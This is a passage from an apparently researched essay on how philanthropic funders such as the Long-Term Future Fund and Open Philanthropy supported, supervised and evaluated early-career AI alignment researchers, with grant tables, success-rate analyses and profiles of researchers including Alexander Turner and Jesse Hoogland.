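Funders can avoid part of this dispute by paying for mentored research. The main example is the LTFF's $316,000 grant for MATS in June 2022. The programme's seven mentors at the time, including Hubinger and Wentworth, took part in a shared office in Berkeley. Parikh explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues that junior researchers had previously had very few chances to try alignment research, and many had found a mentor through a cold email or a meeting at a conference. By 2023 MATS had 15 mentors and many more qualified applicants than places, and the vast majority of participants reported a positive experience.

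Parikh wondered why more organisations didn't run their own large internship programmes. His best guess was that MATS looked after participants much better than an organisation running a small programme for the first time would. One disadvantage he saw was that MATS offers fewer natural routes into a job with a manager than an internship does. Many participants instead went on to LTFF grants for independent projects or continued with the same mentor.

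MATS received money from the fund and also sent it applicants. The seven grants in the payout table for work after the programme total about $461,000, almost one and a half times the grant to MATS. The programme lasted eight weeks, while most of these grants lasted between three months and a year. Unless their mentors stayed involved, most participants worked longer without guidance than with it. Only one of the seven entries includes mentors' names.

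The LTFF also paid for several other kinds of guided work:

| Grantee | Amount | Length | Source of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $32,000 | 4 months | Two mentors during a MATS extension in London |
| Alan Chan | $12,321 | 4 months | Research visit with David Krueger, a professor at Cambridge |
| Max Kaufmann | $45,000 | 9 months | Work with Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, and others |
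| Julia Karbing | $60,000 | Not stated | Supervised internships for Oxford students |
| David Lindner and Jérémy Scheurer | $4,300 | Not stated | Interpretability programme at Redwood Research |

One of Feuillade-Montixi's mentors, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, had received a one-year research stipend from the LTFF only a month earlier. This suggests that independent researchers can mentor one another, though in this case neither of them had a manager. The fund also paid for more general support. It gave Carson Jones $10,000 to help alignment researchers improve through one-on-one conversations, and JJ Hepburn $80,000 to coach people in AI safety on health and wellbeing.

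A mentor could also make a manager more willing to approve a grant. Hubinger was only moderately excited about an anonymous researcher's $33,000 project, but his opinion of it rose significantly because the applicant would work closely with people at an established safety organisation. He also had mixed feelings about a $3,273 project by David Reber, and relied partly on the record of Michael Cohen, the researcher Reber would work with.

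### PhD students

A PhD provides a supervisor for several years, and Gleave thought there was generally a strong case for funding talented people to do one on a relevant topic. He recommended $250,000 for Amon Elders to study AI safety at a British university. He often hesitated over such grants because good candidates can usually get money elsewhere, which creates adverse selection. Elders was an exception because Brexit had made him ineligible for most other funding, and he ended up with five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge.

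PhD supervisors usually know how to do research but may know little about alignment. The participant who defended independent work in 2020 argued that someone studying AI safety in an ordinary PhD programme is almost an independent researcher. Gleave saw a related danger in another grant, which gave an Oxford student $41,869 to supplement a low stipend. He thought it reasonable for students to start by imitating the people around them, because that is where they will get the best feedback. But employers tend to hire people who have already worked on similar topics, so a student's early choice of topic can last. Gleave thought there was about a 25% chance that this student wouldn't move to more relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant.

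One solution is to support supervisors who already work on alignment. In 2021 the LTFF gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for students and computing at his new Cambridge laboratory. Gleave estimated that students from a safety-focused laboratory would save six months to a year after graduating, because they would already know the literature. He also thought mentorship might soon become less of a bottleneck, as more senior safety researchers graduated and looked for university posts.

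Open Philanthropy supported PhD students on a larger scale. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists eleven students who would share about $1.84 million over five years. Including the three previous classes, the total is 33 students and about $7.5 million, or roughly $226,000 each. Eight of the eleven profiles include an adviser's name. Two of these students were working with Krueger, and Gleave was also among the eleven.

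These fellows had a supervisor and considerable freedom. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave them a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable and encouraged them to form a community with other students and professors. Its current programme for individuals offers similar freedom, since it will consider students with other funding if that funding restricts their research topic or requires them to teach.

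A master's degree can serve the same purpose for less money. The LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 to study at Stanford after its managers compared him with MATS graduates who would barely qualify for a grant. They judged him better than the typical MATS graduate at setting his own direction and motivating himself. They also thought a master's carried less personal risk than independent research, because universities provide more social support and mental health safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues noted that he might get less mentorship in alignment than someone extending a MATS project.

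### What does a grantee have to report?

The LTFF required a report from every grantee but usually examined the research closely only before a renewal. Mukobi, for example, reported that he had published several papers, had been accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and was graduating in March instead of June. He therefore didn't need the whole grant, which saved the fund money.

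The clearest published example of a stricter condition is a grant outside alignment. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to spend a year studying ways to protect people's safety and productivity. A committee of several funders gave him $53,000 and promised the other half if he submitted a satisfactory progress report after six months. The LTFF paid half of each instalment. The request was fairly large, and the committee didn't yet know whether the project would succeed in the long run. An alignment fund could do the same for a year-long stipend, but the grantee would then face some of the uncertainty of a six-month grant.

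The fund also sometimes asked an outsider to check a decision. Before paying the anonymous researcher who worked with a safety organisation, it showed the grant to Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who thought it looked "pretty solid". Because the public couldn't judge the grantee, this review made the managers more accountable for their choice, but it didn't assess whether the researcher later did good work.

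Closer monitoring would have taken a lot of time. The LTFF paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Spending five hours reviewing the results of each one would have taken about 1,600 hours, or nearly 24 hours a week over the period. Managers usually worked 3 to 10 hours a week, so the reviews would have filled the entire schedules of two to eight of them. Kagan's complaint about relatively little supervision was fair, but the fund couldn't have fixed it without hiring people or making fewer grants.

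In 2020 Habryka said that if a new organisation grew to a budget of $1 million a year, the LTFF couldn't evaluate its work well enough to justify funding it, and he doubted that it could even at $500,000. He thought the fund's light process worked well for small projects and for established organisations that other evaluators already followed. Gleave agreed that it was good for small grants but didn't hold large ones accountable enough. He was more optimistic that the fund could change, perhaps by creating separate teams for small and large grants. The largest grant in the 2023 payout table was $401,537, so the fund mostly stayed within the limits Habryka had described.

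A light process makes sense for small grants because the fund can lose only a modest sum on each. But the LTFF could have lost as much on twenty weak stipends of $50,000 as on one bad organisation with a budget of $1 million, and nobody would have had the same reason to investigate the stipends.

Organisations may supervise their researchers better, but it can be harder for a donor to tell what a particular grant to one achieved. When Parikh considered giving $72,827 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a workshop in Japan, he pointed out that an organisation can present its most attractive project to a funder and then spend the money it saves on something less useful. Because of this and some concerns about Conjecture, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been. Funders have less reason to worry about money being shifted this way when they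 support an individual with a single project.

### Rules about time and money

Open Philanthropy has published more detailed rules for individuals in its *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which also cover grants for independent study and career exploration. By default, a grantee who takes a full-time job must return money in proportion to the time left on the grant. If they join a paid mentorship programme or take another temporary opportunity, Open Philanthropy pauses the grant, usually for up to six months. Part-time work extends the grant by one week for every 40 hours.

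Open Philanthropy's guidelines include an example of a grantee with $30,000 for six months of full-time study who takes a 20-hour-a-week job during the last two months. The grantee can study for a seventh month to make up the missing hours, or stop on time and return $5,000.

These rules fit the idea of a grant as a bridge to something better. A grantee can accept a job or a place with a mentor without wasting the grant, and the funder gets back money the person no longer needs. The rules also turn the forum critic's suggestion about returning unused money into a written policy. But they depend on grantees to report changes honestly, and they cover hours and income, not the quality of the research. Because they don't require a mentor or a research report, someone could follow every rule while spending six months on a hopeless idea.

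Manifund relies more on public proposals, which anyone, including funders and experts who had no part in the grant, can compare with what the researcher later produced. The LTFF moved the other way in 2021, when it made public reports optional for grantees (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues 2021, *July 2021*). Publishing a proposal doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the work, and it may encourage researchers to promise results that strangers can easily recognise. A regrantor who knows the grantee well, as Hubinger knew Hoogland, can probably learn more from a conversation.

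### What has changed since 2025?

No funder of individuals appears to have introduced a general rule that grantees must have a mentor. Coefficient Giving asks applicants for a short proposal, a personal statement, a budget, a CV, any university transcripts and answers to some other questions. Its published conditions after payment still concern other income and changes to a degree programme. In May 2026 it began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grant programmes, and planned to do so for only a few weeks. Coefficient Giving still makes the final decisions, and the change affects how it chooses grantees, not how it supervises them.

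The grantees Coefficient Giving presents as successes rarely worked alone for long. Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree at University College London, where she did research with PhD students. Robi Rahman combined part-time study with internships, Bryce Cai took an internship at SecureBio, and Cecil Abungu spent six months with each of two research groups. These hand-picked examples suggest that Coefficient Giving values grants that lead people into institutions, though it doesn't require grantees to join one.

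Coefficient Giving pays for mentorship mainly through a separate programme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which has supported training and mentorship programmes among other work. An individual can therefore receive money from one programme and guidance from an organisation funded by another, but has to find and win a place with that organisation.

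The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund removed an informal kind of accountability. Parikh wrote in the closing announcement that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. These fund managers remembered who had used a grant well, and much of what they knew was never made public. Some of that knowledge will remain useful in Lightcone Commons, where Habryka and Parikh are taking part in the first round. Parikh is also advising the Transformative AI Fund.

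The new fund should have more time for its grantees, because Lowe Lundin runs it full-time and is hiring a colleague who will spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* suggests a funder who has seen many similar projects can make introductions and warn grantees about what usually goes wrong. Lundin seems less inclined than Gleave to steer people towards institutions. He worries that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. His quarterly reports are due to include an assessment of impact, so the fund will need to learn what its grantees have done. Lundin hasn't yet said what grantees will have to report.

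## How did funded researchers turn out as a group?

The broadest published check on LTFF grants comes from an outsider, Nuño Sempere. In June 2021 he tried to find out what the people and groups the fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019 had done in the two or more years since. His review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), rates 23 grants worth $803,650. He left out five more, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

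Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and rated the grant on what he found. He contacted very few people, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much he could learn without help. He counted a grant as successful if the grantee had done what the fund said the money was for, or something of similar value if the plan had changed. The averages in the last column are calculated from his totals.

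| Outcome | Grants | Value | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Excluding the six that Sempere couldn't rate, the share is 11 of 17, or 65%. Depending on how those six turned out, the true share for all 23 is between 48% and 74%. Sempere gave a success rate of 30 to 40% but didn't show how he got it. The closest figure in his table is 41%, the share of the money that went to the 11 successful grants.

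The grants with unknown outcomes were also the largest on average, at $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for the rest. So more than a third of the money went to work that a fairly diligent outsider couldn't assess two years later.

Sempere at first leaned toward counting silence as failure. He changed his mind after following up some of the grants, because several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. But excluding the grants with unknown outcomes assumes that they went about as well as the others, and he had no evidence for that. Even if the 17 rated grants were a random sample of everything the fund might support, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 41% to 83%.

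Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 for his videos on AI safety. The videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming a similar grant each year. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund deserved only part of the credit, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected. He accepted, though, that views matter only if they lead to new researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and that such effects are hard to measure.

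The other was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere doesn't speak Russian and relied largely on the organiser, who told him that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020 and that the centre had since become financially independent. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

He kept the rest private because he thought a negative public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his judgements were probably wrong. He shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Nobody else can check his ratings or see which kinds of work did badly.

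Very little of this is specific to alignment research. For example, *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) includes a two-year Harvard postdoc on the psychology of effective altruism. Sempere counted only one upskilling grant, so his table provides almost no evidence about the many beginners the fund supported a few years later.

### People who had already done the work

Sempere's most useful finding for funders is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. A colleague who had read the private version found few surprises in it, and thought that people and groups who had previously produced something valuable generally did so again. He distinguished this track record from appearing prestigious. On this view, a good blog post on the topic should count for more than a degree from a famous university. The LTFF chose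 Joseph Bloom partly because of research he had already written up.

Some of the pattern may arise because Sempere could rate only what he could find, though. People who have published before tend to publish again, and a newcomer who learned a great deal and then took a job would have left much less evidence for him to rate.

Sempere's finding suggests a system in which people work on a problem unpaid, show that they can do it, and then get a grant. He noted that this has drawbacks but did not list them. An obvious one is that it favours people with savings or undemanding jobs. The finding also gives funders little help in choosing whom to fund for the first time, which is the hardest decision when funding early-career researchers.

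When a reader asked which kinds of grant had gone well, Sempere replied that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations. Most individuals with a research direction had done visibly well, and those who had done less well seemed to have had vaguer plans. He doubted his judgement of the plans, because a plan can look vague once it has failed, and he had seen only the fund's descriptions, not the applications. Recipients of grants for conferences and workshops had generally delivered what they promised.

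The forum critic who called the LTFF sceptical of independent researchers cited the comparison with organisations as evidence that the fund was too hesitant to support them. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the numbers are small and because managers who are choosier about individuals will fund individuals who do better on average, even if the next individual they turned down would have done worse than the next organisation.

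### Is a high success rate good news?

Sempere found his figure of 30 to 40% intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction was that the results were so positive that the fund probably wasn't taking enough risk. Another commenter left out the grants with unknown outcomes and counted six that went better than expected, five that went as expected and six that went worse. This commenter thought the nearly even split showed that the managers had judged their grantees' chances well.

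All of these readings are possible because a success rate doesn't measure how large the successes are. Suppose one fund makes ten safe grants, each producing research worth 3 units, and another makes ten risky grants, of which one produces research worth 50 units and the rest produce nothing. The second fund produces more in total, 50 units rather than 30, even though only one of its ten grants succeeds. Sempere's top category would treat a result worth 3 units and one worth 50 alike, provided both were better than expected.

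Sempere still found it odd to become more optimistic about a fund because more of its grants had failed. To work out when that would make sense, he imagined a bag of "golden tickets", "sure things" and "duds". Failures are encouraging if they show that the fund is avoiding sure things, and if a sure thing is worth much less than the average of the golden tickets and duds the fund chooses instead. But he doubted that real projects divide so neatly. He expected their value to follow a power law, in which most results are small, a few are very large and there are many sizes in between. A funder should then expect less from someone whose projects keep failing.

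One commenter defended the worry about too much caution. They argued that a fund that prefers typical, safe-looking applicants may reject the exceptional ones, and its average grant could then be worth less than one chosen by lottery. The commenter didn't believe the LTFF was that bad. They also imagined a funder who expected a fifth of its grants to produce 80% of the value, then found that the best fifth had produced only half. The funder might have overestimated how unequal results are, missed the exceptional applicants or been unlucky. The commenter conceded that Sempere's categories couldn't settle the matter, since they measure results against expectations.

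Another reader wanted an extra category for grants that had gone extremely well, because hits-based giving depends on whether any grant belongs there. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the weakest parts of his review. A single grant could have produced 99% of the value, and the table would not show it.

### Upskilling grants

In 2023 another grantmaker asked what fraction of people with LTFF upskilling grants were doing useful work in their field several years later. An LTFF manager replied that the fund had published nothing on this, but that light internal checks suggested the grants were often quite useful for speeding people up and getting them into good work, sometimes in a different area from the one they had studied. The manager thought this usually happened soon after the grant ended.

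The manager first said that the fund had been making these grants for only one or two years. After someone pointed to a $10,000 grant from early 2019 for a person preparing for a PhD in machine learning, the manager corrected this to say that the fund had made them in large numbers for only a few years. The fund was planning retrospective evaluations, particularly of upskilling grants, if possible with an outside group to reduce bias. The manager hoped to have firmer data to share within a few months.

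The LTFF doesn't appear to have published those evaluations before it closed. The encouraging results of its internal checks are therefore known only through a manager's impression, with no sample size, definition of useful work or count of people who left the field.

The closest thing to a figure comes from an informal check of at most 20 minutes that someone described in a forum discussion. They looked up about 18 recipients of early-career LTFF grants and found at least 14 doing clearly relevant work in AI safety, effective altruism or reducing global catastrophic risks. They couldn't quickly tell what the other four were doing.

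If the 18 were typical, at least 78% stayed in or near the field, which is a good result for grants meant to help people enter it. The person who did the check called it a moderate update against the worry that these grantees were "bycatch", people whom a field attracts but has no real use for, but didn't think it should change other people's views much. They didn't explain how they chose the 18, and the check counted relevant work in any of these areas, which is much easier to do than good alignment research. Another participant objected that LTFF grantees are the most persistent and accomplished applicants, and so the least likely to end up with nothing to do.

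### Why there are so few reviews

Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review. The executive director of EA Funds welcomed the review and wondered about paying for more, perhaps $2,000 for any evaluation that forum readers scored highly enough, whatever its conclusion. But he worried that payment from the fund would encourage flattering reviews, or at least make people suspect flattery.

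Others suggested cheaper or more thorough methods. One person proposed automatically sending every grantee a form showing their original application and asking how well they had met its aims, with random checks to encourage honesty. Another, sceptical of self-assessment, preferred even a very quick outside review that recorded whether there was any sign the project had happened. A third proposed spending 2% of a fund's grants on an external evaluation. For the LTFF, this would have been about $350,000 from January 2022 to March 2024, or roughly $750 for each of its 468 grants. That would pay for a search, a few emails and perhaps a short interview, but not for an expert to read a year of research.

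Someone involved in the LTFF's work was sad about the lack of public retrospectives and said that better ones would be among their top priorities if they had more time. The fund's managers looked closely at past work mainly when grantees applied for renewals. People who leave the field don't usually reapply, so the managers would have learned most about the grantees who wanted to continue. An outside review was even harder because some grantees stayed out of the public reports.

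### Surveys that start with the successes

Open Philanthropy started with people who had promising careers and asked how they had got there. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey of about 200 people that he and his colleague Claire Zabel ran between September and November 2020. They mostly invited people they or their advisers knew and expected to do especially valuable work for the long-term future.

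Rose asked respondents how much various influences had increased the good they expected to do. Organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit given to the 34 organisations, pieces of writing and groups he asked about. On a different measure that included conversations with particular people, those conversations received about 30%. Some individuals had as much influence through advice and introductions as organisations did.

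Before the survey, Rose and Zabel would have found it plausible that a handful of efforts had over 100 times as much impact on respondents as the rest. The actual distribution looked much flatter. This is mild evidence against a few programmes producing nearly all the benefit, but it concerns how people entered the field, not the value of their research.

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds programmes that bring people into the field, has also released results from a similar 2023 survey. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, reports that 60% of respondents, answering without a list to choose from, named a programme or organisation the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often (82 of 329 people), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (66).

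Grants to individuals hardly feature in her table. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy, seven named the FTX Future Fund and six named MATS. The LTFF isn't listed, although the table includes influences named by only five people and the fund had made hundreds of grants by then. Its grants may still have mattered, since people asked about the course of their careers may think first of the book or friend that interested them in AI, and only later of their funder. Still, the table is slight evidence against the view that these grants were decisive for many people.

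Both surveys also mainly cover success stories, a problem Rose states plainly. Their results can be used to estimate the share of successful people who had been through a programme, but not the share of a programme's participants who went on to succeed. For example, the 82 people who named university groups would be about 8% of the membership if the groups had 1,000 members in the relevant years, but less than 1% if they had 10,000. Neither survey could reach people who had tried the field and left, except by accident.

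Bergal works on the team whose programmes she recommends, and she wrote partly to persuade more people to join in. She acknowledges that such work can do harm, for instance by giving influence to people who make the field worse, but believes the benefits have been substantially larger.

### Follow-ups since 2024

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that graduates of MATS and three other mentorship programmes that Open Philanthropy funded had contributed to research on interpretability, evaluations and loss of control, and that one recent MATS graduate had won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference. The award shows that MATS can attract or produce an excellent researcher, but MATS was training more than 100 people a year by then, so one prize doesn't show how the typical participant does.

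Berger also mentions that Open Philanthropy's staff predict the main outcomes of grants they approve and keep track of those predictions. A table of the predictions for individual researchers, with the results, would be better evidence than anything in the surveys. It would show whether staff could tell in advance who would do well, even if outsiders disagreed with their definition of success. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published one.

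A small-grants programme run through the blog Astral Codex Ten has followed up with its grantees more systematically. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects reports from people funded in late 2021 and early 2024, across many fields. Grantees wrote the updates themselves, and many hadn't sent one, in some cases because the request had gone to their spam folder. Still, the first entry, on antibiotics, notes that no update arrived that year and refers readers to the one from 2022. An LTFF list with such an entry for each grantee would at least have shown how many hadn't sent an update.

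MATS has tracked its alumni's careers, and participants in the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* cited the results in response to the worry that safety training supplies people to projects that make AI more powerful. One calculated from an alumni analysis that about three people went into such work for every 100 who went into safety, excluding independent researchers. Another, who referred to "our alumni", cited longer-term data showing eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, or over 12 capabilities jobs per 100 safety jobs. The gap suggests that the ratio depends a lot on when careers are measured and who is counted.

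Even the less favourable ratio is reassuring if a safety researcher does about as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm. Some participants thought the harm could be much greater than the good. One argued that safety methods that work on current systems can speed up AI development without solving the safety problem for much more capable ones, so you may not be able to tell from a job title which side of the ratio a person belongs on.

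### What would have happened without the money?

No funder has published how many similar people went on to relevant work without a grant, so it's unclear how many careers the grants changed. Suppose 78% of early-career grantees go on to relevant work, as the check of 18 found. The grants would have changed the careers of about one grantee in twelve if 70% would have done such work anyway, and more than half if only 20% would have.

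Sometimes a grant mainly affects when someone enters the field. Bergal quotes a grantmaker who had received a career development grant from Coefficient Giving and taken part in a fellowship. They thought they would probably have entered AI governance eventually, but that the grant and fellowship together made them useful much faster. If a grant brings someone into the field a year early, its direct benefit is a year of work, and crediting it with a whole career would overstate that benefit many times over. An early start can also lead to better opportunities later, so the true benefit may be somewhere in between.

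The LTFF was well placed to test whether its grants helped people stay in the field. Its managers rated applications, and when the fund ran short of money in 2023, it put on hold many grants that it would have made a year earlier. An evaluator could have compared people funded before the shortage with similarly rated people whose grants were put on hold, leaving out those who were funded later. The evaluator would need about 93 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 70% rate of staying in the field from a 50% rate. The fund made more than enough grants for this, but perhaps not enough to people with similar ratings who did the same kind of work.

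Such a comparison could measure the ordinary benefits of a grant, but it would be much worse at detecting the rare, very large benefits that hits-based funders say they are paying for.

### No field-changing research yet?

The alignment researcher who had himself benefited from early-career funding doubted that it had achieved much. In a LessWrong discussion, he compared funders to a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines pays best. He wrote that they had tried early-career grants quite a few times and that no field-changing research had come of it yet. Many people in his own MATS cohort had received grants to continue their projects, and relatively little seemed to have resulted, though he had no statistics. He didn't want funders to stop, but he thought they should raise their standards somewhat and try other methods too, especially as more people were now applying for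 the easy money.

He called this a small update, because everyone had known the chance of success was low. The arithmetic supports him. If one grantee in 20 becomes a research lead, a group of 23 will contain none 31% of the time. A funder who found no leads among 23 grantees couldn't rule out a true rate as high as 12%. Field-changing research is presumably rarer, and if one grant in 100 produces it, 23 grants will produce none 79% of the time.

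The more grants a funder makes without a field-changing success, the stronger the evidence that such successes are very rare. The LTFF's payout table for January 2022 to April 2023 has about 60 grants of known length for technical AI safety research or study. If one grant in 100 changes the field, there is still a 55% chance that none of those 60 would. A funder who initially thought success rates of one in 100 and one in 1,000 were equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 37% after 60 grants without a success. That drop is worth noticing but isn't a reason to give up. After 300 such grants, the probability would be about 6%.

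These calculations depend on people having recognised any successes by now. Important research can take years to produce and longer to be appreciated, so a 2023 grant with no visible results yet may not have failed. Another participant replied that funders hadn't properly tested the idea, because they made most grants too short and demanded results too soon.

People also disagree about whether research is the right thing to count. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one participant argued that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and most of it by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the danger. On this view, a grantee who published nothing important but later advised a government well would count as a success, but few of the methods above would identify them.

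Research leads are easier to find, because they usually have an organisation, a team or a public research programme. If one in 20 grantees became a lead, the chance of finding none among those 60 would be under 5%.

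## Which funded independent researchers went on to lead research?

At least four people these funders supported early in their alignment careers now direct other people's research: Alexander Turner, Jesse Hoogland, Marius Hobbhahn and Joseph Bloom. Jessica Rumbelow and Jeffrey Ladish applied for money to start organisations. John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy received grants to continue working independently, and their influence on other researchers doesn't depend on running a team.

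### Alexander Turner

The LTFF approved six awards for Turner or a team he led, worth about $457,000 in all.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $30,000 | A thesis on AI systems that optimise mildly and accept correction |
| September 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Early 2021 | $30,000 | A formal account of how to avoid side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley |
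| March 2023 | $115,411 | Research by a team of five on steering vectors |
| April 2023 | $220,000 | A year of research on shard theory and interpretability |

The first three rows come from the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report and the rest from Bergal and colleagues, whose list of Turner's earlier grants omits the 2019 grant. Oliver Habryka evaluated the grants, and the 2021 report repeats what he wrote about the first two, so readers can follow his opinion of Turner's work over four years.

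In 2019 Turner was a PhD student working on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka admired how Turner had entered the field. He had posted reviews on LessWrong of many mathematics textbooks, asked early for advice about what to study, and started on real subproblems well before finishing the usual reading. His ideas had led to work with DeepMind's safety team.

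Habryka had much less faith in the research itself. He thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several other researchers had told him the same. He also worried that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches. He recommended the grant because people whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work, and he wrote that without them he wouldn't have supported it, or at least not with as much money.

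In September 2020 he was still sceptical, but Turner's results had made him more open to the approach. He also now argued for the grant on the grounds that a promising approach may depend on a single person when most people doubt it, whereas one more researcher adds little to an approach everyone believes in, because someone else will probably pursue it. By 2021 he had also heard that Turner was helping other promising researchers enter the field, and he approved the third grant without much further investigation.

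In 2023 Habryka still disagreed quite strongly with Turner's choice of direction and wasn't excited about shard theory either, but he thought these grants were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work in a direction Habryka thought would be fruitless, and had found more than Habryka expected. Habryka considered it more important to reward someone who proves him partly wrong than someone whose results he could have predicted.

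A funder could easily abuse this reasoning, because almost any competent researcher will sometimes surprise an evaluator who expects nothing. Habryka had better grounds because he had followed Turner's work closely since 2019, and other researchers had told him that it had changed their thinking. Still, he had to overrule his own opinion of the research to make the first grant, and a fund whose managers backed only work they personally believed in would probably not have funded Turner.

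Turner is now best known for later work on a different subject, steering vectors. To make one, researchers record a language model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and take the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes something else shifts the text towards love, with no retraining. Habryka thought this was an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do much more of it. MATS's *Alex Turner* profile calls steering vectors a "now-staple technique" and traces them to work he supervised in the programme on a network that solves mazes.

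The LTFF also gave two of Turner's collaborators $40,000 to turn the research into academic papers. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that both papers were available as preprints, though they didn't think a conference or journal had yet published either. They had worried that better steering would make AI models more commercially useful and so speed up AI development, but Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision.

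Turner was leading research before he had a job. In September 2022 the LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 to continue work on shard theory, which Turner had helped to formulate, and a month later it gave David Udell $100,000 to spend a year with Turner's group, Team Shard. Turner writes on his website that he joined Google DeepMind in November 2023, only seven months after the fund approved his $220,000. The fund hadn't yet paid that money when it published its report, and it isn't clear how much of it he took.

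His title at DeepMind is research scientist, so his work with MATS is clearer evidence that he directs others. He and Alex Cloud still run Team Shard, a mentoring group within the programme. According to Team Shard's notice for summer 2026, each participant will have a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with each mentor, and a weekly team lunch.

### Jesse Hoogland

Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had cofounded a health-technology start-up before he turned to AI safety. According to Timaeus, the research organisation he later cofounded, he then spent two terms in MATS under Evan Hubinger and worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge. The LTFF had supported that laboratory in 2021, so it contributed indirectly, in a small way, to his training.

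In 2023 he and his colleagues wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. This approach studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at sudden changes called phase transitions. It draws on singular learning theory, which the LTFF had paid Liam Carroll to explain to computer scientists a few months earlier. Manifund regrantors Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave the group $143,200.

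Richardson reviewed the grant for Manifund in 2025. He counted it as a success if it settled whether the approach was viable, even if it produced no major results, and he thought it had shown that the approach was viable. Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers and seemed to have confirmed that phase transitions exist and matter. Richardson said his own understanding of the research was shallow, and he gave weight to Wentworth's and Kosoy's endorsements of it.

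The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later gave Timaeus $500,000. Richardson thought the group would probably have raised its later money without Manifund, but that the regrants let it start several months sooner and made it more secure. Hoogland agreed that the regrants had sped up the start by months. He was also fairly sure that the early support had played a significant role in winning the later grants, because other funders could see who was backing the group and why. Manifund wrote in 2025 that public comments from Hubinger and Kidd had likely helped Timaeus raise more from SFF.

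A year later, Manifund reported in *Regranting in 2026* that Timaeus had merged with an organisation called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest grant for AI safety. Manifund calculated that if its regrants to Timaeus had bought a share in a start-up, the stake would have grown 53-fold to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since 2023. It concluded that this one project had made the whole programme worthwhile.

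That conclusion fits poorly with Richardson's review. The stake would repay $5.2 million only if Manifund deserved at least 68% of the credit for the $7.6 million. If Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, the chance that it needed Manifund was below 50%, so Manifund's share of the credit is worth less than $3.8 million. Manifund could also claim some credit for the months it saved, but the 53-fold figure doesn't measure those.

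The grant still looks very good on more modest assumptions. If there was only a 20% chance that Timaeus needed the money, the regrantors' credit would be worth about $1.5 million, more than ten times what they gave. A larger weakness is that the $160 million is itself a grant. It shows that Coefficient Giving expects a lot from the merged organisation, but the research it pays for has not happened yet.

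Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 list of people it hoped to recruit, describes Hoogland as executive director of Timaeus and "now cofounder of Resolution". He has led several research projects at Timaeus and helped with outreach and operations, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* profile. He shares direction of the science with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who left academia in early 2025 to become Timaeus's director of research, as Murfet explains in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* profile.

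### Marius Hobbhahn

The LTFF gave Hobbhahn $30,103 in February 2022 for research on AI safety. In May it gave him another $50,000 to pilot a programme that would approach promising people and nudge them to enter the field sooner. Each grant has a single line in the payout table, and the fund never published its reasons or the pilot's results. He did a PhD in machine learning and worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch, according to MATS's profile *Marius Hobbhahn*.

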